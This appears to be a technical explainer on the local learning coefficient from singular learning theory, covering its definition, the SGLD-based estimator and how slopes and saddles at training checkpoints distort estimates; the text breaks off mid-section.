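# Estimating the local learning coefficient at points that are not minima

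## What the local learning coefficient is and why its definition needs a minimum

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a statistical model, usually a neural network, is around one setting of its weights. A model is degenerate there if the weights can move in many ways without making its predictions noticeably worse. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe built for models in which different parameters can produce the same predictions. A low LLC means the weights have a lot of freedom to move in this way, and the theory counts such a setting as simple. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted Watanabe's global quantity to a single point in weight space and proposed a sampling method for estimating it, which they ran on networks of up to 100 million parameters.

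Much of the interest in the LLC comes from tracking it through training. Researchers save the weights at intervals, estimate the LLC at each of these checkpoints, and look for places where the curve bends or jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that in transformers these curves change at the same time as identifiable events in the network's development, although so far researchers have matched the two only after training ended. The same review defines the LLC for weights at a local minimum of the loss. Checkpoints from the middle of training are rarely at one, so most points on these curves estimate a quantity that is not defined there.

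### The loss, and what makes a model singular

Let w be the d weights of a network, and let p(y|x,w) be the probability the network assigns to output y given input x. The population loss L(w) is the average of −log p(y|x,w) over the true distribution of the data. We cannot compute this average exactly, so in practice we use the training loss L_n(w), the same average over n training examples.

A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the weights, is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. Neural networks are singular because, for instance, when a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter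 Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss (u + v)², which stays the same if u rises and v falls by the same amount. The model has two parameters, but the data constrain only their sum.

### Counting nearby weights with low loss

The LLC makes this kind of counting precise, including in cases where "number of constrained directions" has no obvious meaning. Lau and colleagues start from a local minimum w* of the population loss and draw a closed ball B around it, small enough that L(w) ≥ L(w*) everywhere inside. They then fix a tolerance ε > 0 and collect the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. (Here ε is a tolerance on the loss. In the later sections the same letter stands for the step size of a sampler.) Call the volume of this set V(ε). As ε goes to zero,

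V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ = λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out and the volume follows a plain power law. In terms of information, halving an already small tolerance then costs λ extra bits to specify where the good weights are.

The first example is the bowl L(w) = w₁² + w₂², which has its minimum at the origin. The weights with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. This area is proportional to ε to the first power, so λ = 1.

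For L(w) = w₁²w₂⁴, again at the origin, we can replace the ball with the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, which does not affect the exponent. The loss is below ε when |w₁| < √ε/w₂². Every value of w₁ in the square satisfies this when |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), and the allowed range of w₁ narrows as |w₂| grows beyond that. The two parts have a total area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the ε^(1/4) term dominates, so λ = 1/4. If the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the disc in the bowl shrinks to a ten-thousandth of its area, while the low-loss region here keeps about a tenth.

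The bowl is the regular case, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. With d weights, the volume scales as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, and the steepness of the bowl affects only the constant c. Degeneracy can only lower the exponent. For Ji and colleagues' (u + v)², the low-loss region is a strip with area proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2, whereas a regular model with two weights would have λ = 1. A loss such as w₁²w₂² has multiplicity m = 2 because both weights give the same smallest exponent, 1/2, and its low-loss area scales as ε^(1/2) log(1/ε).

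For a general loss, the exponent comes from Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry. The theorem guarantees new coordinates u in which the loss gap L(w) − L(w*) becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d). The change of coordinates multiplies the volume element by u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d), up to a positive factor. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is already in this form, with every h equal to zero, and its ratios are 1/2 and 1/4. For the bowl, the substitution w₁ = u, w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and the area element into |u| du dv, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The powers are even because w* is a minimum, so the gap is never negative.

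### Why the exponent measures complexity

The link to learning runs through the free energy, F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw, where the integral runs over the ball and φ is a prior density on the weights. The lower the free energy, the more of the Bayesian posterior lies in that ball. Under conditions that come up below, Lau and colleagues obtain

F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

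The term nL_n(w*) measures how badly the weights fit the data, and λ log n measures how precisely the data must determine the weights. If two minima have equal loss, the posterior increasingly concentrates near the one with the smaller λ as n grows. In a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2, and λ log n is the penalty for the number of parameters in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard tool for choosing between models.

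This result is about Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that the result does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure used to train networks. This limitation holds even at an exact minimum, so it is separate from the problem that checkpoints may not be minima.

### Where the minimum enters

The definition requires a ball around w* in which no weight has lower loss than w*. If the loss decreases in some direction from w*, every ball around w*, however small, contains weights with lower loss, so the definition cannot be applied.

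The theory behind the volume formula also requires w* to be a minimum. In an appendix that sets out the formal conditions, Lau and colleagues define λ through the integral of (L(w) − L(w*))^z over the ball, as a function of the complex number z. The largest pole of this function is at −λ. If L(w) − L(w*) is negative anywhere in the ball, raising it to a fractional power no longer gives a real number.

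Lau and colleagues also assume "relatively finite variance". This means that all the best weights in the ball make the same predictions and that, for some constant c > 0, the log likelihood ratio r = log p(x|w*)/p(x|w) satisfies E[r] ≥ c · E[r²] for every w in the ball. E[r] equals L(w) − L(w*), so it is negative at any w with lower loss than w*. Since E[r²] is never negative, a single such w in the ball makes the inequality fail for every c. At a true minimum, the assumption holds if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, but they regard it as unclear whether it holds for real data.

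Two further conditions are milder. The prior must be positive at w*, and for the free-energy expansion, w* must be at least as degenerate as any other point in the ball with the same loss. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the general rule behind the second condition, which is that the learning coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients in it. With L = w₁²w₂⁴, for example, the point (0, 0.1) has λ = 1/2, since only w₁ matters near it. But a ball of radius 0.2 around it reaches the line w₂ = 0, where the exponent is 1/4, so the ball's free energy reflects the 1/4. A smaller ball solves this problem, but it doesn't help when w* is not a local minimum, because every ball around w* then contains points with lower loss.

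### What happens on a slope

Suppose we ignore the requirement and apply the recipe at a point w* where the loss has a nonzero gradient g. In a small enough ball of radius r around w*, L(w) is approximately L(w*) + g·(w − w*). "Within ε of the loss at w*" has two natural readings, and they give different answers.

The one-sided reading keeps the original condition, L(w) < L(w*) + ε. Every weight on the downhill side satisfies it for any ε, and so does a thin layer on the uphill side. With two weights, the region that satisfies it has an area of about πr²/2 + 2rε/|g|. As ε goes to zero, it approaches half the area of the disc, and a volume that tends to a positive constant has exponent 0.

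Under the two-sided reading, the condition is |L(w) − L(w*)| < ε. The weights that satisfy it form a slab through w*, perpendicular to the gradient g and 2ε/|g| thick. With two weights, the slab's area within distance r of w* is about 4rε/|g|. With d weights, its volume is still proportional to ε because only the thickness depends on ε, so the exponent is 1.

Algebraic geometers use a definition that covers functions of either sign, and it agrees with the two-sided count. Saito (2007), in *On real log canonical thresholds*, defines the threshold as the smallest α for which |f|^(−α) is not integrable near the point, which is 1 for a linear function. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, allow any power k in the resolution formula, not just even ones, so the ratio is (h + 1)/k. On a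 slope, h = 0 and k = 1, so the ratio is again 1.

Neither number depends on the model, because wherever the gradient is nonzero, one can choose smooth local coordinates in which L(w) − L(w*) is the first coordinate, and Lau and colleagues prove that such changes of coordinates don't affect volume exponents. Consider two networks with a million weights each. The first has the loss w₁, so the other 999,999 weights have no effect, and the second has the loss w₁ + w₂² + w₃² + … + w₁₀₀₀₀₀₀². At the origin, the one-sided count gives 0 and the two-sided count gives 1 for both networks. If the first term were w₁² in each loss, the origin would be a minimum, and the LLC would be 1/2 for the first network and 500,000 for the second.

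*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) uses an absolute value in its definition, but this does not extend the definition to points that are not minima. The paper also requires a neighbourhood in which no point has lower loss than the point being measured, and there the absolute value does not change which points are counted.

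The free energy definition also fails at a point that is not a minimum. With a single weight, a slope g > 0 and an interval of radius r, and ignoring the difference between L_n and L, the free energy is F_n ≈ nL(w*) − ngr + log(ng). Subtracting nL(w*) and dividing by log n would recover λ at a minimum, but here the result tends to minus infinity as n grows, at a rate that depends on the choice of r.

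All of this concerns the limit as ε goes to 0. At a fixed, large enough ε, a measurement taken slightly off a minimum can still reflect the minimum's shape. For example, the loss L = w₁² + … + w₁₀² has an LLC of 5 at its minimum. At a point 0.01 away, the loss is 0.0001, and the weights with loss below 0.0001 + ε fill a ball with volume proportional to (0.0001 + ε)⁵. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this volume shrinks about 96,000-fold, close to the 100,000-fold that an exponent of 5 predicts. The volume stops shrinking and the exponent falls to 0 only when ε drops below about 0.0001. How large ε must be depends on the point's distance from the minimum, which is usually unknown at a checkpoint.

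### Three ways of not being at a minimum

The phrase "not a minimum" covers three situations that differ a good deal in how much harm they do.

The definition uses the population loss L, but training minimizes the training loss L_n, and the two rarely have their minima in the same place. In the simplest regular example, estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 from n samples, the minima are about 1/√n apart. The minimum of L_n is therefore not exactly a minimum of L, but the gradient of L there is small and shrinks as n grows. Lau and colleagues tested this case on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearities and for which theory gives the exact coefficient. Estimates at minima found by SGD were about as accurate as estimates at constructed minima of the population loss. This is reassuring, but the test conditions were favorable because the networks could represent the true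 distribution exactly and SGD had already reached a minimum.

At a saddle, the gradient is zero but the loss falls in at least one direction, so checking the size of the gradient would not distinguish it from a minimum. At the saddle w₁² − w₂², the one-sided set contains the whole region where |w₂| > |w₁|, so its exponent is 0. For the two-sided set, put u = w₁ + w₂ and v = w₁ − w₂. The gap becomes uv and the area scales as ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1, as on a slope. A flatter critical point can have a lower exponent (the loss w₁³ gives 1/3), so the two-sided exponent still partly reflects degeneracy. But it can never exceed 1, however many weights there are. Saito shows that the threshold can exceed 1 only where the set on which the function vanishes has at least two dimensions fewer than the whole space. Near a saddle, the weights with loss exactly L(w*) form a surface between higher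 and lower loss, which has only one dimension fewer. Lau and colleagues mention the hypothesis that SGD learns a task in stages by moving from one saddle to the next, so saddles may be common stopping places.

A network in the middle of training is usually on a slope, since its gradient is nonzero while its loss is still falling steadily. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), one of the main studies to track LLC estimates through training, acknowledges that its checkpoints typically violate the conditions of the definition.

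Finishing training does not reliably fix this. Minibatch noise keeps the weights moving around a minimum, so they don't settle in it, and most runs stop when the compute budget runs out, whether or not the gradient has reached zero. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that stochastic optimisers are not guaranteed to reach exact minima. A classifier that already gets every training example right may have no minimum to reach, because scaling up its final layer keeps lowering the cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues add that there is no clear way to tell whether a given checkpoint is a minimum of the population loss.

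Some researchers, including Ji and colleagues, change the loss so that the checkpoint becomes a minimum. Most keep the ordinary loss and run the standard estimator, which compares the average loss of weights sampled near the checkpoint with the loss at the checkpoint. The estimator returns a number even when the checkpoint is not a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, reserves the name LLC for minima and calls the number obtained elsewhere a finite-scale response, meaning a measurement that depends on how far from the checkpoint, and how high above its loss, the sampler can move.

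## Running the estimator step by step

To leading order, the free energy of a small ball around a minimum w* is nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n. Subtracting nL_n(w*) and dividing by log n therefore leaves the LLC, λ(w*). Lau and colleagues call this the idealized estimator. Nobody can compute it for a real network, because the free energy requires an integral over a ball with as many dimensions as the network has weights. In practice, researchers avoid the integral by making a series of replacements, some of which have much stronger theoretical support than others.

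### Replacing the ball with a restoring term

A sampler confined to a ball needs some way of handling the boundary. Lau and colleagues drop the boundary and use a Gaussian factor that shrinks smoothly with distance from the checkpoint. The weights then follow the density

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The inverse temperature nβ sets how strongly the density favors low loss, and the restoring strength γ sets how strongly it favors weights near w*. In a direction where the loss is completely flat, the weights spread about 1/√γ from w*.

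The free energy of this Gaussian version has the same form as before, but with a coefficient λ̃ in place of λ(w*). Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two coefficients are equal under certain conditions on γ. Their experiments agree with the conjecture, but they have no proof and leave the exact conditions to future work.

Some condition on γ must be necessary, because a Gaussian is positive everywhere. If γ stays fixed while n grows, a minimum with lower loss than w* will eventually dominate the integral, however far away it is. In practice the sampler is unlikely to reach such a minimum, because it starts at w* and takes a limited number of small steps. But this means that the restriction to a neighborhood of w*, which the ball imposed in the definition, now depends partly on the length of the run.

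### Replacing the free energy with an average loss

The next replacement comes from *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012). Let F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw, so that F(1) is the ordinary free energy. The derivative of F at any β is the average of nL_n(w) over weights sampled at that β. Since F(0) = 0, the mean value theorem implies that this derivative equals F(1) at some β* between 0 and 1, and β* is unique because the derivative always decreases as β increases. The free energy therefore equals the average of nL_n(w) over weights sampled at inverse temperature β*.

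The right temperature, β*, depends on the model and the data, but Watanabe proved that β* log n tends to 1 as n grows. So β = 1/log n is approximately right for every model that meets his conditions. He named the average of nL_n at this β the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC. Lau and colleagues use a localized WBIC, the same average taken under the density with the restoring term.

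The volume law explains where log n comes from. Since the volume of weights within s of the minimum loss grows as s^λ, weighting each of them by exp(−nβs) gives an average s of λ/(nβ). Multiplying by n gives λ/β, which matches the λ log n in the free energy when β = 1/log n. Multiplying by nβ instead gives λ itself, and this is the estimator:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

where E is the average over the sampled density.

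We can check this on two losses with known coefficients, using L in place of L_n and computing the averages exactly. With n = 1,000,000 (so nβ is about 72,400) and γ = 1, the formula gives 1.000 for the bowl w₁² + w₂², whose LLC is 1, and 0.241 for w₁²w₂⁴, whose LLC is 1/4. The second estimate is low because the restoring term cuts off part of the long flat valley, and the error shrinks as n grows.

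Watanabe's theorem assumes that the weights lie in a compact (closed and bounded) set, that a minimum of L over the set lies in its interior, and that the "relatively finite variance" condition holds. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) restate the result for the LLC in *From Global to Local*. Under these assumptions, λ̂ is unbiased in the limit of large n. If the model can also represent the true distribution exactly, the variance of λ̂ is at most λ/(2 log n), plus smaller terms. For λ = 100 and a million examples, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 1.9. The Gaussian version violates the compactness assumption because its weights are unbounded. Lau and colleagues state that Watanabe's proof extends to it directly, but the estimator then recovers λ̃.

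The errors in this replacement disappear slowly because they shrink only as 1/log n. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identified one of them. On average, n times the sampled loss is lower than nL_n(w*) + λ log n by a positive constant called the singular fluctuation, so λ̂ is too low by that constant divided by log n. In Imai's simulations of a mixture of two Gaussians with λ = 3/4, the constant was about 0.59 at n = 200, which gives an error of 0.11 in λ̂, or 15% of the true value. If the constant stayed the same, halving the error would take 40,000 examples.

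Imai's correction applies when w* minimizes the population loss L. In practice w* comes from training on L_n, so L_n(w*) is lower than at the population minimum, which raises λ̂. In a regular model with d parameters that can represent the truth, the error Imai corrects and the error from training both average d/2 before the division by log n, and they cancel. Watanabe warns that the error from training is much larger than d/2 in singular models, and advises against using the loss at the fitted weights. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they use the same data twice, but report no ill effects in their experiments.

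### Replacing the exact average with noisy gradient steps

To estimate the average, we need samples from the density. Lau and colleagues obtain them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added at every step. From the current weights w, each step adds

Δw = (ε/2) [−nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε.

Here L_m is the loss on a minibatch of m examples, and ε now stands for the step size. The first term in the brackets moves the weights downhill, and the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint. The noise pushes every weight in a random direction.

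Under mild conditions, weights updated with full gradients and infinitely small steps would, in the long run, be distributed exactly according to the density. SGLD uses finite steps and minibatch gradients, and Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, acknowledge that it therefore loses the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which applies the estimator to reinforcement learning, describes an expected bias that depends on the step size and persists in the limit of many steps. Its size is an open problem. Convergence theorems exist for step sizes that shrink over time, but the LLC estimator keeps the step size ε fixed.

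### The procedure

Put together, one estimate takes the following steps.

1. Choose the inverse temperature nβ (n/log n in the standard version), the restoring strength γ, the step size ε, the minibatch size m and the number of steps. The result can depend on all of them.
2. Compute L_n(w*), the loss at the checkpoint over the whole dataset. This is the reference loss.
3. Set w = w*.
4. Draw a minibatch and record its loss L_m(w) at the current weights.
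5. Compute the gradient of that same minibatch loss and apply the SGLD update.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the chain has run its full length.
7. Discard the losses from the burn-in, the early stretch in which the average loss is still rising from its starting value.
8. Average the remaining losses. If there are several independent chains, average over those as well.
9. Subtract the reference loss and multiply by nβ.

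Step 4 makes one more approximation by using the minibatch loss at each sampled point, where the estimator calls for the loss over the full dataset. The minibatch loss is noisy, but it is correct on average if each minibatch is a fresh random draw. Lau and colleagues instead shuffle the data once and then work through the minibatches in order. The minibatch loss requires no extra computation because the gradient computation already produces it, so an SGLD step takes about as long as a training step.

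The last step makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. With a million examples, an error of 0.001 in the reference loss or in the average changes λ̂ by about 72. Hitchcock and Hoogland nevertheless use the chain's first minibatch loss as their reference loss, instead of the full-dataset loss.

Chain lengths vary widely. Lau and colleagues ran four chains of 400 steps each for a small image classifier with 1.9 million weights, and 20 chains of 200 draws each for a transformer with 3.3 million weights. For their largest linear networks, they ran 50,000 steps and kept only the last 5,000.

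### Deep linear networks with known coefficients

Testing the estimator requires models with a known LLC, and there are few of these. The largest are deep linear networks. The function such a network computes depends only on the product of its weight matrices, and many different weights give the same product. For instance, multiplying one layer's matrix by an invertible matrix and the next layer's by the inverse leaves the product unchanged. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in terms of the layer widths and the rank of the product.

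Furman and Lau compared the estimator with this formula on random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The smallest networks had two to five layers, and the largest had up to 40. Furman and Lau randomly reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices to make the networks more degenerate. Each network then labeled its own dataset of 100,000 or a million random inputs, so its weights were a global minimum. Each size class had between 54 and 100 runs, and some chains diverged. Lau and colleagues' paper includes the same experiments with the same settings, so the two papers count as one test.

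The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across all six classes, including at the minima that SGD found after 50,000 training steps. According to Furman and Lau, the earlier evidence for the estimator's accuracy came from toy models with two weights.

This agreement is limited evidence. The labels contained no noise, so a trained network had no noise to fit, and its training loss could not fall below that of the true weights. The experiment therefore does not test Watanabe's warning about using the loss at fitted weights. Furman and Lau also developed their tuning advice on deep linear networks, where they could compare the estimates with the true values, which is not possible for a transformer.

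The formula's value may also differ slightly from the LLC being measured. The formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among all the global minima, while the experiments measure the LLC at one randomly chosen minimum. Lau and colleagues don't expect a large difference but say they aren't certain. The two can differ in small networks, such as one with two 2×2 matrices whose true product is zero. There the formula gives 1.5, which is the LLC where both matrices have rank one, but the LLC is 2 where the first matrix is invertible and the second is zero.

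### Checking SGLD against a more exact sampler

Furman and Lau also tested the sampling step separately, on a small network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. They compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses gradients over the full dataset and accepts or rejects each step to correct for the finite step size. The network again labeled its own data, and both samplers started from the true weights. The two estimates agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets.

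This suggests that minibatch noise and finite steps do little harm, at least on a small network with a well-chosen step size. It doesn't show that either estimate is correct, because nobody knows the LLC of this network. Both samplers also used the same starting point and step size, so they could have missed the same regions.

### The 2025 benchmark of samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland used the deep linear networks as a benchmark for comparing samplers. They used four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million weights, with 100 random problems in each. This time the labels contained noise. Each run was a single chain of 50,000 steps that started at the true weights, with γ = 1 and the first 90% of the losses discarded. They varied the step size and measured the relative error, its spread across networks, the share of runs that failed numerically, and how often two estimates were in the right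 order.

The benchmark covers five samplers. One is plain SGLD. Two adaptive versions, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, give each weight its own step size. RMSPropSGLD scales the step based on the recent size of that weight's gradient, and AdamSGLD also averages the gradient over recent steps. The other two samplers, SGHMC and SGNHT, give the weights momentum and apply friction to it.

RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD performed best. These two adaptive samplers stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the others, and their estimates had less spread. Every sampler reached an average error of zero at some step size, but this alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Steps that are too small tend to give low estimates and steps that are too large give high ones, so the error has to cross zero somewhere in between. For plain SGLD, a significant share of runs diverged at the step sizes where its average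 error was near zero. At 100,000 weights, the advantage of the adaptive samplers was less clear.

The adaptive samplers also ordered the networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, including steps too small for accurate values. This matters to anyone who only wants to know whether the LLC went up or down. Of the two, Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because its failures are obvious. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump orders of magnitude above d/2, the theoretical maximum, whereas AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually and its loss curve may look normal.

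Hitchcock and Hoogland also explain why existing theory does not account for these results. A 2011 theorem they cite implies that Langevin sampling with a fixed step size diverges if the gradient of the log density grows faster than linearly with distance. They prove that the loss of a deep linear network with M layers is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2M, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when there are two or more layers. The standard convergence theorems for SGLD, including those for shrinking step sizes, assume limits on this growth, so they do not apply to these networks.

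A one-weight example shows why the estimates can be good anyway. Suppose the loss is w⁴, with the step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the dataset of a million examples that Furman and Lau used for their largest networks. The weight diverges only if |w| goes above about 26, where each gradient step overshoots zero and lands further out than it started. A chain that starts at zero is very unlikely to get there in 50,000 steps.

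With the same settings, the chain explores little of the density. In a direction where the loss is flat, the noise moves a weight by only about 0.03 over the whole run. The restoring term with γ = 1 would let the weight spread out to about 1, but this would take on the order of 100 million steps. So in these tests, the short run does more than the restoring term to keep the sampler near w*. Hitchcock and Hoogland think understanding what determines the region a chain effectively covers is central to explaining why these samplers work.

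### Points with a slope

None of these papers compares the estimator with a known value at a point where the loss has a substantial slope. The linear-network tests start at exact minima or at weights that SGD had trained to a minimum. The MALA comparison and the 2025 benchmark start at the true weights.

One experiment by Furman and Lau follows deep linear networks through training as they learn matrices of higher and higher rank, and the estimate rises each time the training loss drops. This isn't a real exception, because at every checkpoint they replaced the labels with the network's own outputs, which makes that checkpoint a global minimum, where the gradient is zero.

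Other experiments run the estimator on the original loss during training, but have no known answer to compare with. Lau and colleagues did this for ResNet18, an image classifier. They removed negative estimates and diverged chains by hand, and report that these were rare. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated coefficients for individual attention heads of a small transformer at a series of checkpoints. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves across step sizes than SGLD, but consistent curves can still be wrong. Testing accuracy at these checkpoints would first require defining the right answer, since the LLC does not exist on a slope.

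## What a slope or a saddle does to the estimate

The estimator has a definite expected value even at a point where the loss has a slope. If the loss is a slope plus a constant curvature, the sampled density is Gaussian and this value has an exact formula. Cai published the general calculation in June 2026. It assumes that the chain samples the density perfectly, which a chain that stops early does not do. The small worked examples below apply these formulas but are not from Cai's paper.

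Below, t = nβ is the inverse temperature, x = w − w* is the displacement from the checkpoint, and g is the gradient of the training loss L_n there. The sampler runs on L_n, so a slope in the population loss affects the estimate only if L_n has it too.

### A slope with no curvature

Suppose first that the loss is linear, L_n = L_n(w*) + g·x. The sampled density is then proportional to exp(−t g·x − (γ/2)‖x‖²). Completing the square turns the exponent into −(γ/2)‖x + tg/γ‖² plus a constant. The samples therefore follow a Gaussian with variance 1/γ in every direction, centred downhill of the checkpoint at x = −tg/γ. At that point the downhill pull, t‖g‖, balances the restoring pull, γ‖x‖.

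The noise has no effect on the average loss, because on a straight slope the uphill and downhill excursions cancel. The average loss is simply the loss at the centre of the cloud, which is t‖g‖²/γ lower than at the checkpoint. Multiplying by t gives the estimate:

λ̂ = −t²‖g‖²/γ.

The number of weights does not appear in this formula, and neither does anything else about the model's degeneracy. The result depends only on the steepness of the slope and on two settings that the researcher chose. (The variance estimator returns the same quantity with a plus sign, so it does not escape the slope either.)

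With ‖g‖ = 0.1 and t = 1,000, the formula gives −100 at γ = 100 and −10,000 at γ = 1. The second value could hardly occur in a real network, because the centre of the cloud would be 100 units from the checkpoint and the loss there would be lower by 10. A classifier's cross-entropy cannot go below zero, so its estimate cannot be lower than −t times the loss at the checkpoint. A real loss has to level off or turn upwards before it falls that far, so the calculation needs to include curvature.

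### Adding curvature

Now let L_n = L_n(w*) + g·x + ½xᵀHx, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If we take the eigenvectors of H as coordinate axes, the loss splits into a sum of one-weight losses of the form gx + ½hx², where g is now the slope along that axis and h is the curvature. The restoring term is equally strong in every direction, so it splits in the same way. Each direction then has its own independent density, and the estimate is the sum of the directions' contributions. (Cai uses the letter h for something else, the radius of the restoring term, with γ = 1/h².)

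Along one axis the density is proportional to exp(−tgx − ½(th + γ)x²). As long as th + γ is positive, this is a Gaussian with mean −tg/(th + γ) and variance 1/(th + γ). The average of x² is the variance plus the square of the mean. Putting both averages into gx + ½hx² and multiplying by t gives the contribution of this direction:

th / (2(th + γ)) − t²g²(th + 2γ) / (2(th + γ)²).

The first part, the curvature term, is what the estimator would return if the checkpoint had no slope in this direction. The second part, the slope term, can only lower the estimate. Setting h = 0 recovers the linear result.

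Ji and colleagues note that the curvature terms sum to half of the "effective number of well-determined parameters" that David MacKay introduced in 1992. Each direction contributes about one half to the sum if its curvature is far above γ/t, a quarter if it equals γ/t, and almost nothing if it is far below. Ji and colleagues need only these terms because their altered loss has its minimum at the checkpoint, so g is zero.

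### When the restoring term is weak

Suppose every direction curves upwards and γ is much smaller than th in all of them. The contribution of one direction then simplifies to ½ − tg²/(2h). The quantity g²/(2h) is the height of the checkpoint above the lowest point of the parabola gx + ½hx². Adding up d directions gives

λ̂ ≈ d/2 − tΔ,

where Δ is the checkpoint's total height above the floor of the quadratic.

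The weak restoring term lets the sampler slide to the bottom of the bowl and spread out there, where the average loss is d/(2t) above the minimum loss. Multiplying this excess by t gives d/2, the correct LLC for the bowl's minimum. But the estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, which is Δ above the minimum loss, and this choice of reference loss causes the whole error.

In one direction, the bottom of the parabola is g/h away from the checkpoint, and the samples have a standard deviation of 1/√(th). If z is that distance measured in standard deviations, the direction contributes ½(1 − z²) to the estimate. The contribution is zero when the checkpoint is one standard deviation from the minimum and negative when it is further away. This matters even after training has levelled off, because minibatch noise can scatter the checkpoints around the minimum. If they were scattered as widely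 as the sampler's samples, z² would average 1 and the estimate would average zero, however many weights the network had. If the scatter had a tenth of that variance, the estimate would be 10% too low on average.

According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, the estimate can reasonably be interpreted as an approximation to the LLC near any local minimum. By the weak-γ formula, the checkpoint's height Δ above the minimum must be less than a tenth of λ/t to keep the error below 10%. With a million examples and the standard temperature, t is about 72,400, so for λ = 100 the checkpoint's loss must be within 0.00014 of the minimum.

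The formula fails if some direction has a slope but almost no curvature. There, th never dominates γ, so the contribution stays close to the linear value −t²g²/γ, which is large and negative when γ is small. With t = 1,000, γ = 1 and a slope of 0.1, a direction with h = 1 contributes −4.5 and one with h = 0.01 contributes about −495.

Even without a slope, the sum of the curvature terms in a real network may not settle at a simple count of directions. Ji and colleagues computed the curvature spectrum of all 144 attention heads and MLP blocks of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, and found no gap between stiff and flat directions. As they raised t/γ, more directions contributed and the sum kept growing, roughly as (t/γ)^0.6 for t/γ between 10⁴ and 10⁶. They measured each weight relative to the typical size of the weights in its tensor.

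### When the restoring term is strong

At the other extreme, γ is much larger than th in every direction. Both terms then shrink in proportion to 1/γ, and the total becomes

λ̂ ≈ (t/γ) (tr(H)/2 − t‖g‖²),

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures. Cai calls this the tight-tether limit.

In this limit the samples are little more than Gaussian noise around the checkpoint with variance 1/γ, plus a small shift downhill. Lau and colleagues note that adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the weights raises the loss by about ½σ²tr(H), a familiar measure of how flat a minimum is. With σ² = 1/γ, this is the trace part before multiplication by t. A strong restoring term therefore turns the estimator into a flatness measure with a penalty for slope. That measure depends on how steep the curved directions are, whereas the LLC of a bowl does not. Lau and colleagues also warn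 that a very large γ overwhelms the signal from the loss and makes the sampler insensitive to the local geometry.

One possible response to a negative estimate is to raise γ, which keeps the sampler near the checkpoint. In a single direction with h = 1, g = 0.1 and t = 1,000, the checkpoint is 0.1 from the minimum and only 0.005 above it in loss, and the LLC at the minimum is 0.5.

| γ | Curvature term (the estimate if g were 0) | Slope term | Estimate |
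|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −5.000 | −4.500 |
| 100 | 0.455 | −4.959 | −4.504 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | −0.868 | −0.822 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | −0.0100 | −0.0095 |

Raising γ from 1 to 100 makes almost no difference, because the curvature of the loss (th = 1,000) still determines where the samples go. Beyond that, the estimate shrinks towards zero but never turns positive, so it never reaches 0.5. The curvature term shrinks faster than the slope term, so the slope term goes from ten times as large at γ = 1 to twenty times as large at γ = 1,000,000. The stronger pull from a larger γ therefore makes the estimate a worse measure of the curvature, even though the number looks less alarming.

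### What decides the sign

For one direction with positive curvature, the estimate is negative when

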